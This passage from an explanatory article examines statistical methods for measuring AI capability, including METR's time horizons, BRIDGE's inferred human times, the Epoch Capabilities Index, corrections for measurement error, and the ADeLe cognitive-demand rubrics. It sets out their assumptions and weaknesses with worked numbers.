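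The intervals around horizon estimates are wide. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. Much of this uncertainty is common to all systems, because a task set with unusually easy long tasks makes every system's horizon longer. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any particular system's horizon.

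Changing the tasks can also affect the estimated growth rate. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

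### What a single feature buys

The abilities in an ordinary response model have no natural zero or unit. METR gets both by expressing ability as human completion time. Anyone can understand a horizon of two hours without knowing which systems or tasks were in the analysis, and a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon.

Using human time also removes most of the estimation problems caused by a small sample of AI systems. METR estimates two numbers for each system from that system's results on all the tasks, rather than 228 difficulties from a few dozen related systems. Adding another system leaves the existing horizons unchanged, and a task that no AI system has passed still has a definite difficulty.

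Reading tests offer a precedent. The Lexile scale, which the company MetaMetrics began developing in the 1980s, calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. It places readers on the same scale, and a reader whose score matches a text's should understand about 75% of it. A teacher can therefore match a pupil to a book that no pupil has been tested on. METR's choice of a 50% success rate is as much a convention as Lexile's 75%. The main practical difference is that a computer can calculate a book's difficulty in a moment, while somebody has to spend eight hours on an eight-hour task to measure its difficulty.

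Adding a second feature might improve the forecasts, but each system would then have more than one horizon. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar codebase added 2 units of difficulty. For a system with a slope of 1, that would make the horizon about 7.4 times shorter, so a two-hour horizon in familiar code would fall to 16 minutes in unfamiliar code. Evaluators would have to publish both numbers or average them over some assumed mix of work. METR's single number is already such an average, over whatever mix its task set happens to contain.

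### From two seconds to 27 hours

In the 2025 study, horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months, although o3 was already above the trend. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set was running out of tasks that the best systems failed. No task in the set took longer than 30 hours, and few took nearly that long. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so it is hard to locate if the system passes most of the long tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

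Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems on new, harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November 2026. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

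The 2025 study extrapolated its trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 167 hours around September 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the trend may change, but the 2025 study's dates clearly no longer match the trend.

Human times are harder to obtain for longer tasks. Five successful attempts at a 27-hour task would take 135 hours of professional work, and about twice that if half the attempts failed after a similar effort. Kinniment and colleagues therefore have to estimate difficulty as well as measure how long people take. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. If those estimates were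 all double the true times, a horizon that depended on them would be about twice as long as it should be.

The November report also has an appendix on a second statistical model, MCI. The 27-hour figure comes from the time-horizon method and doesn't cover the judgment-heavy tasks METR tried in the same round.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. The November figure was close to the original forecast. It's hard to say whether progress slowed after Claude Opus 4.6 or the 12-hour estimate was too high, because the task set is new and the intervals on the old one were so wide.

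### Inferring human time from AI results

METR starts with human times and uses them to interpret AI systems' results. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) instead start with the AI results. They estimate task difficulty from those results, measure how it relates to human time on METR's tasks, and use that relationship to infer human times for tasks that nobody has timed.

The first step is to fit a standard two-parameter response model, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, to the results of many systems on several benchmarks. The benchmarks include METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to open-source software), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work in 44 occupations) and Cybench (security challenges). Only 51% of the system-task pairs had results. The estimated difficulties were not very sensitive to these gaps, since estimates from a random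 half of the available results had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones.

The second step is a regression on METR's tasks:

$$\ln(\text{human time}) = \text{intercept} + \text{slope} \times \text{difficulty}$$

The relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time was roughly linear, with an *R*² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. If a task takes people 30 minutes, one that is two units harder should take them about 30 × 2.26², or 153 minutes. A system has an even chance of succeeding at tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, so the same line converts its ability into a time horizon, which is the human completion time for those tasks.

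Liu and colleagues checked the inferred times on two benchmarks with some human data. Annotators had sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median inferred time rose from band to band. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from the task descriptions, gave answers in too narrow a range. On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded time, with an *R*² of 0.45. Cybench records how long the first competitors took to solve each challenge, whereas METR averages the times of successful contractors.

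The Cybench test left out every challenge that no system had solved, because the response model can't estimate their difficulty reliably. Anyone building a harder test would find inferred times most useful for those tasks. METR can place a task on its scale before any AI system has tried it, as long as someone has measured or estimated how long it takes a person. BRIDGE needs no people for a new task, but it needs several AI systems to attempt it, and preferably some of them to pass. It would also assign a long human time to a task that is easy for people but hard for AI systems, such as some visual puzzles.

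Using BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues estimated that the horizons of the best systems were doubling about every six months and had reached roughly two hours by the end of 2025. They present the growth rate as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but it's only partly independent because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to convert into minutes and includes METR's tasks in the fit.

The two-hour figure is also well below METR's estimate. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, and METR estimated 289 minutes for that system on the same 170 tasks. Part of the gap may come from the direction of the regression. METR's method predicts difficulty from human time, while BRIDGE predicts human time from difficulty. When the correlation is imperfect, the two fitted lines differ because a regression pulls its predictions towards the average. With an *R*² of 0.81, a line fitted in METR's direction would multiply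 human time by about 2.7 per unit of difficulty instead of 2.26.

If the typical calibration task takes people 4 minutes, a horizon of 289 minutes in METR's direction would become about 128 minutes in BRIDGE's. The same adjustment would change a doubling time of six months to a little under five. BRIDGE's direction is the right one for inferring how long an untimed task would take people, but METR's seems closer to what readers will take a system's horizon to mean. The other benchmarks in the fit could also account for some of the difference.

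### An index without hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index also estimates difficulty from AI results, but for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it doesn't convert the estimates into human time. According to Liu and colleagues, Epoch AI fits the curves by least squares, minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual benchmark scores, with a penalty on extreme parameter values. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives those two systems as the highest-scoring on the index in November.

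A gain of 10 points on the index doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work. New results can also shift the scores of older systems, because Epoch AI estimates all the systems and benchmarks together. By contrast, a system's METR horizon changes only if METR revises the tasks, the human times, the system's runs or the fitting method.

In return, the index can use any benchmark that enough systems have taken, even on subjects where nobody has timed people, and it needs only the overall scores. An analyst who wants hours can regress the logarithm of METR's horizons on the index for systems that have both. The two correlate across systems, but the converted values would depend on METR's timings and be least reliable for systems stronger than any METR has measured.

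The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the choice of unit. At the end of 2025, the index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first. Liu and colleagues suspect the rankings differ because the two analyses used different benchmarks. Converting the index into hours would not have resolved the disagreement, because any conversion that gives higher scores more hours keeps the systems in the same order.

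## Testing whether human time tracks difficulty for AI systems

METR assumes in its formula that every doubling of human completion time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. If that is wrong, two systems whose horizons differ by a factor of ten might have nearly the same ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AI systems, the latest of which was Claude Mythos.

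### Fitting a curve instead of a line

They began with METR's original formula and a version in which all the systems share one slope, which they used as a baseline because it predicts better. Model 1 keeps the common slope but replaces METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,\big(\theta_i - f(\log_2 t_j)\big)$$

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline (a smooth curve made of short joined pieces) that can rise at any rate but never fall. All 26 systems share the same curve, and a system's 50% horizon is the human time at which *f* equals that system's ability.

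Model 2 is the explanatory response model described earlier, in which a task's difficulty is *f* plus a family effect and a residual. It also allows for correlation between a system's repeated runs on the same task. In 83% of these sets of runs, the results were unanimous, meaning that the system passed every time or failed every time. If each run were an independent draw with the chance of success that the baseline gives for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous.

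Residual difficulty explains some of this, since most systems will fail every run of a task much harder than its length suggests. But a system can also be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Model 2 therefore draws a separate chance of success for each system-task pair, centred on the value predicted from ability and difficulty, so that repeated runs do not count as independent evidence. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, eight runs would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

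### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

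Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units as human time increases from 3 to 30 minutes, and by 1 unit for each tenfold increase after that. A system with a 3-minute horizon that gains 0.2 units of ability then has a 30-minute horizon, but another gain of 0.2 takes it only to 48 minutes. Where difficulty rises slowly with human time, a small error in estimated ability also causes a large error in the horizon.

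The correction matters most for six systems, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons METR had estimated at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the curve give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole task set, and poorly only within the flat stretch. They don't establish why the stretch is flat. It may be due to which tasks METR happened to have at those lengths, and new tasks could produce other flat or steep stretches. They warn that the relationship isn't guaranteed to stay linear beyond the current limit of 30 hours, so the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November need the same check.

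To compare the models on unseen tasks, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. One of their scores tests the horizon directly. For a 50% horizon, it adds a penalty of 0.5 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer task. For an 80% horizon, the penalties are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, so a horizon that is too long is penalized more than one that is too short. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the task families, for a total of 12 comparisons.

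Both new models scored better than the baseline on all 12 systems, and the baseline beat METR's original formula on 11. Much of the improvement came from the six systems in the flat stretch. For most individual systems, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero, so the case for the curve rests on the pooled results.

Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted Model 2's ability estimates, which have no unit, to fit the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The most surprising result was that the two sets matched almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.996, and that METR's figures were visibly closer to these abilities than to Model 2's own horizons.

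This happened because an ability estimate draws on a system's results across the whole task set, where a straight line is a good approximation. The flat stretch causes errors only when the analyst converts ability into minutes. METR's chart therefore shows ability very well, and its steady upward trend still reflects a steady rise in ability, but the minutes on its axis are unreliable between 2 and 30.

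### What a flatter curve does to the horizon

METR published its own sensitivity analysis in March 2026. Several of the results follow from how the slope in the success formula affects the estimated horizons. If a strong system passes 75% of two-hour tasks and the slope is 1, its 50% horizon is 6 hours and its 80% horizon is 90 minutes. A flatter curve through the same point, with a slope of 0.7, lengthens the 50% horizon to 9.6 hours and shortens the 80% horizon to 80 minutes. For a weak system that passes 25% of two-hour tasks, the same change shortens the 50% horizon from 40 minutes to 25.

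METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that month. The penalty had flattened the curves in this way, raising the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowering those of weak ones, and generally lowering 80% horizons.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take people a few seconds, so if a system passes 90% of them when the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitted slope becomes shallower. METR showed this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

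METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves that approach certainty more slowly, and the simplest took a rolling average of the pass rate. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, but the estimates stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

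A common slope, which Nguyen and Fithian later used as their baseline, gave the best predictions for held-out task families. Estimating a separate slope for each system seems to add more noise than information. A common slope also keeps the ranking of systems the same at every success level and makes every system's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately. As METR (2026) explained in January, a system that improves on tasks it rarely passes can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR recommended a spline that can only fall as tasks get longer. When it fitted a separate spline for each system, the splines predicted no better than the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian think their version succeeded because all the systems share one curve.

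METR also recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, about 15% of the total, in case developers had trained on them. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five remaining problems are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong at this kind of optimisation problem in general. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

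### Errors in the human times

The human times are approximate. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and concluded that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the time that skilled people would typically take. Researchers' estimates are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. METR relies on these estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks, including most of the longest ones.

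Random errors in a feature make its effect look weaker. In an ordinary regression, and approximately in METR's, the fitted slope is

$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\text{variance of true log times}}{\text{variance of true log times} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

METR's tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, so errors in researchers' time estimates shrink the slope only slightly when it is fitted to all the tasks. They shrink it much more over a narrower range. If tasks were spread evenly on a log scale between 1 and 8 hours, the variance of their true log times would be 0.36. The errors have a variance of about 1.1, so a slope fitted only to these tasks would be about a quarter of its true value.

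Errors also tend to exaggerate the longest times. If 40 tasks really take 4 hours and 10 really take 16, and errors halve or double each task's time at random, about 25 tasks will have a recorded time of 8 hours, and 20 of those will really take 4. A system that can do every 4-hour task and no 16-hour task would pass 80% of the tasks recorded as 8 hours.

Both effects lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest systems but shorten 80% horizons. The 80% horizons shrink because when a long task has a short recorded time, the curve predicts success and the system fails.

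METR tried two corrections. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours long lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%. For the second correction, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on systems older than Claude Opus 4.5.

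The extrapolation is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. But the correction also brought the other methods closer together. With a common slope, the estimate fell only from about 8.4 hours to 7 hours 51 minutes. The agreement suggests that the curves seemed to disagree partly because some are more sensitive than others to errors in the times, and that 12 hours was probably too high.

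ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of late November 2026 included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the growth rate, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

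The doubling time barely changed. If all the human times were half what they should be, all the horizons would be too, and they would still double at the same rate. Only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times of long tasks would then be too short. If, for example, recorded time rose only as the 0.9 power of true time, METR's estimate of growth in the logarithm of the horizon would be 10% too low.

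### How few tasks the 2025 horizons rested on

For most of 2025, the best systems had horizons between one and four hours, but METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range, as shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. HCAST's published descriptions reveal the topics, so a developer could lengthen its systems' horizons by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

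shash42 also reproduced the exponential trend from each system's overall accuracy alone, by assuming the same slope for every system, and suspected that horizons add little to accuracy. This works because with a shared slope, as in the Rasch model, the number of passes determines the ability estimate. But it takes the human times to turn that ability into hours.

A METR staff member, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve either. Replacing it with a straight line still gave exponential growth. The staff member attributed this to the tasks being spread over a logarithmic range of lengths and systems' raw scores having risen at a roughly steady rate.

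Another objection was that human time predicts success well only because of SWAA, the set of tasks that take a few seconds. When a commenter removed those tasks, the *R*² between human time and average success fell from 0.83 to 0.51. One of SWAA's creators replied that *R*² always falls when the range of a feature shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, however strong its real effect. The slope is better evidence, and it barely changed. Average success fell by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of human time with SWAA and 7.6 without it.

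METR's researchers largely accepted the complaint about the number of tasks. One of the 2025 study's authors replied to shash42 that the limited number and range of tasks was among the top reasons people overrate time horizons. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a study author explained that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. In January 2026, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more.

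The enlarged set still did not settle the shape of the trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian response model with four different growth curves. All four fitted the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies METR's time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, some of them outside software. It sets a minimum standard for a meaningful horizon by excluding from its main comparison any benchmark on which, for more than half the systems, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, the average multiplier is about 1.8.

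On benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best systems had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating websites and desktop applications, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Many of the human times were rough estimates. For one mathematics exam, METR derived them from the 180-minute time limit.

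Human time can miss much of what makes computer use hard for AI systems. At METR's average slope, a horizon 50 times shorter means that a computer-use task is about 3.4 units harder than a software task that takes a person equally long. For one of these benchmarks, its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with how long a task takes a person.

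Questions about videos did not meet METR's standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes of video. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts had no clear effect on accuracy.

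However, METR used video length because it could find no human completion times. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question about it in a few minutes, so the failure reflects a poor substitute for human time. The price of freelance programming jobs also failed as a substitute, with no significant relationship to whether o1 could do them.

Human time can also stop predicting success as systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the relationship appeared strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though there were few questions and the time people needed for them varied little. METR proposed a response-model analysis to test whether errors in the benchmark's labels were one cause of such results.

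The largest test outside software covers ordinary office and professional work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks from the US government's list of what each occupation involves. They gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job rated the answers and reported how long the task takes. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers met that standard.

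A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. Starting from a 60% success rate, that is a drop to about 53%. The researchers fitted METR's 2025 data in a similar way and got 1.08, which would mean a drop to about 34%. (METR's average for individual systems is steeper still, about 2.0 per tenfold increase, probably because combining strong and weak systems in one regression flattens the curve.)

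Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons their slope was so shallow. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only reduced METR's slope to 0.99. Fitting each language model separately produced few steep slopes. They calculated that the reported times would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to hide a slope like METR's.

That calculation may understate the role of errors, because most of their tasks take between 1 and 10 hours. If workers' reports were as noisy as METR researchers' estimates, correcting for the errors would raise the slope from 0.27 to roughly 0.5. That is still only half of METR's figure, so the tasks themselves probably differ. Mertens and colleagues gave the language models all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for at most 700 words, whereas a long METR task may require hours of work with files and tools. Reading or typing can make a task take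 a person all day even if it has few steps where a language model could go wrong.

The slope also varied by occupation. It was 0.39 in personal care and service, 0.29 in computing and mathematics, and indistinguishable from zero in about half of the job families, including law. Newer language models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits METR's finding that a common slope predicts best. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones was greatest on short tasks.

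A shallow slope makes time horizons hard to interpret. The horizons of the best language models in this study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks, but mainly because the curve is nearly flat, so a small gain in success makes the horizon much longer. With a steeper slope of 1.08, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Horizons also depend heavily on the chosen success level. In mid-2024, the best language models had a 60% chance of success on tasks of about 1.5 hours, but the 80% horizon of the best models never exceeded about five minutes, even by late 2025. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates at fixed task lengths. By that measure, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

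## Rating tasks on many cognitive demands

A time horizon doesn't show why a system fails, because the time people need for a task reflects everything that slows them down. A two-hour task might need specialist knowledge, difficult logic or just a lot of typing. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate each task on 18 demands and estimate a system's ability on each one. They posted this method, ADeLe, in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

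Each demand has a rubric, a scoring guide with levels from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to every task, and the ratings of all the tasks in a benchmark form the benchmark's demand profile. An AI system then attempts the tasks, and the researchers plot its success rate against the level of each demand. Each of the 18 curves gives an estimate of one ability, and together these estimates form the system's ability profile. Finally, a statistical model uses a task's ratings to predict whether the system will succeed. The ratings depend only on the task's text, so the model can also make predictions for tasks that no system has attempted.

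The *Nature* study covers 16,108 tasks of 63 kinds from 20 benchmarks, and rating these tasks required 289,944 ratings. The 15 AI systems came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 84% of the tasks right.

### Two rubrics and a sample question

Eleven of the demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, make a task harder without requiring more skill. An unusual question is harder because a system is less likely to have memorised the answer during training. Ten easy additions that count as one task have a higher volume than a single addition, and are harder because they give more chances for a mistake. A separate rating from 0 to 100, unguessability, is low for multiple-choice questions and high for open ones.

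The table below shortens the rubrics for verbal comprehension and verbal expression, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with three examples per level.

| Level | Verbal comprehension | Verbal expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No language to understand, such as pulling levers in a set order | No meaning to convey, such as repeating a sound |
| 1 | Literal statements, such as "close the door for me" | A plain statement, or the choice of an option |
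| 2 | Simple cause and effect, such as why a girl who saw dark clouds took an umbrella | Short, organised messages, such as an email to schedule a meeting |
| 3 | Implied meanings, such as a contradiction between two rules in an employee handbook | Writing that suits its genre, such as brief clinical notes |
| 4 | Several layers of meaning, such as a story told by biased narrators | Sophisticated argument, such as a detailed legal brief |
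| 5+ | Highly convoluted material, such as a contract full of nested conditions | Highly abstract writing, such as part of a graduate mathematics textbook |

The rubrics are designed to rate language demands separately from knowledge demands. For example, working out which chemicals react to form a given molecule takes expertise, but it is only level 1 for expression because the answer is just a formula.

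One question in the study describes a celebrity who is the subject of gossip. If she says nothing, people will believe the gossip, and if she denies it, it will spread further. The question asks which of four statements must then be true. By these rubrics, the question is at roughly level 3 for comprehension, because the reader has to work out what follows from the two choices together. It is at level 1 for expression, because the answer is a single letter. If the question asked for a written explanation, its expression level would rise to 2 or 3 and its comprehension level would stay the same.

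Its highest rating was for understanding other minds. GPT-4o and the human raters both put it at level 5.

### What makes the levels comparable

A 4 in logic should be as demanding as a 4 in chemistry, so the levels need a common meaning. For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues based them roughly on elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. They judged, from statistics on educational attainment and from how specialised subjects become, that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve a question at level *l*, which is one in 10 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the demands.

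Their formal definition assigns a task the "highest" level *l* at which at least 95% of groups of 10^*l* people contain someone who answers correctly. They must mean the lowest level, because a larger group is always more likely to include such a person. With that correction, level 3 covers tasks that between 0.3% and 3% of people can do, and level 4 covers those that between 0.03% and 0.3% can do.

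The researchers did not check the levels by giving the tasks to thousands of people, and they leave proper calibration to future work. The celebrity question shows how far off a level can be. It has four options, so a quarter of people would get it right by guessing, and the definition therefore has to refer to people who can work out the answer. Even then, it seems very unlikely that only one person in 10,000 could. GPT-4o itself answered correctly. The researchers suggest that in such cases either both raters are wrong or something outside the rubrics is affecting the result.

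The scales are also meant to support ratios, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But the levels are defined by how many people can do the tasks, which doesn't justify this. Doubling the level from 2 to 4 makes capable people 100 times rarer, while doubling it from 3 to 6 makes them 1,000 times rarer. The definition better supports comparing differences between levels, since each extra level is meant to make capable people ten times rarer.

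### From a success curve to an ability

For each system and demand, the researchers fit the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\ell - a)}}$$

where ℓ is the level of the demand, *a* is the system's ability and *k* is the steepness. This is METR's formula with the rated level in place of the logarithm of human time, so a system with an ability of 4 passes about half of the level-4 tasks.

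Llama-3.1-405B gets an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and it passed 62% of the tasks used for that curve. If the set contained 500 copies of each level-5 task, its overall pass rate would fall below 40%, but its pass rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Testing a new system never changes an old one's profile, which is also true of METR's horizons but not of the linear logistic test model.

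The ability in the published profiles is the area under the curve from level 0 up. This nearly equals *a* for a system that passes almost everything at level 0, but not for a weak one. If a system passes 30% of tasks at level 0 and *k* is 0.5, its curve crosses 50% at level −1.7, but the area gives an ability of 0.7. The researchers prefer the area because it can't be negative.

Estimates for strong systems depend on extrapolation. Suppose a system passes 90% of tasks at level 3 and 80% at level 5. A curve through those points reaches 50% at level 8.4. If the pass rate at level 5 were 75% instead, the curve would reach 50% at level 7. To constrain the upper end of the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. There are few real tasks at the top levels. The curve for understanding other minds has 13 tasks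 at level 5, and the one for verbal expression has one. Systems released since o1 are much stronger, so useful profiles of them would need many harder tasks and probably new levels.

### Choosing the tasks for each curve

A task with a high demand for logic may also require a lot of knowledge, and a system that fails it could lack either. Tasks that demand only logic would measure it most cleanly, but very few exist. Covering every combination of demand levels would take 6^19 tasks, or about 600 trillion.

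As a compromise, the researchers include a task in a demand's curve only if none of the task's other demands has a higher level. For example, three of their questions have level 2 for identifying relevant information. The first, about a population, counts towards that curve because none of its other ratings exceeds 2. The second has a 3 for attention, and the third, about a 58-year-old man, has a 5 for applied science, so neither counts. The natural science curve uses 3,785 of the 16,108 tasks.

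This rule assumes that other demands don't affect the result much when they are no higher than the one being measured. But they can be equally high, and they can rise along with it. Suppose a system has an ability of 6 for understanding other minds and 3 for logic, and must succeed at both parts of a task. With *k* equal to 1, it passes 78% of tasks that need level 4 for other minds and level 1 for logic, but only 24% of those that need level 4 for both. A set containing only the second kind of task would make the system look poor at understanding other minds when its weakness was logic.

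Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands are correlated in their tasks. An estimated ability can therefore change when evaluators add tasks with a different mix of demands, though not when they add copies of hard tasks. Fitting all the abilities together is one way to address this.

This problem makes one of the study's more surprising results harder to interpret. Systems trained to reason at length, such as o1 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, did much better than others at understanding other minds, as well as at logic and mathematics. Lengthy reasoning may help with understanding people, but the celebrity question is at least as much a logic puzzle as a test of social understanding. If many of the tasks used to measure that ability are similar, better logic could explain the gain. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on a system's size, which is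 easier to believe because larger systems can store more facts.

### Checking GPT-4o's ratings

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 tasks for each demand, with three people rating each task. They discussed any task where their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 tasks on a single rubric. At that speed, rating the whole set would have taken about 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

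The measure of agreement compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters chose levels at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random. The human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings was 0.86 overall, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural science.

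An agreement of 0.86 still corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 levels between two raters. The comparison with random choice also overstates agreement when most tasks have the same level. For example, most of the sampled tasks were level 1 for expression, so a rater who always answered 1 would have scored well. Some individual disagreements were large. On a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, the people rated the demand for applied science 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4. Such random errors flatten the success curves, just as errors in human times flatten METR's.

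GPT-4o rates the tasks and is also one of the 15 systems tested, so it might rate a task as demanding because it can't do the task itself. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o disagreed more with people on tasks that it failed, and found an average correlation of −0.06. But the 18 individual correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Five were larger than chance would normally produce with 50 tasks, so some ratings may be related to GPT-4o's own failures.

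Replacing the rater is a more convincing check. Predictions from DeepSeek-V3's ratings were almost as accurate as those from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was the easiest system to predict with either set of ratings, so its predictability can't be due to its having rated the tasks itself. Ratings by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave somewhat worse predictions. Comparing these raters doesn't rule out a bias that all language models share, which only more human ratings or human test results could reveal.

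GPT-4o's ratings were also fairly stable. When the researchers shuffled the options in 200 multiple-choice questions, the average agreement between its old and new ratings was 0.92, although it was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

### What common benchmarks demand

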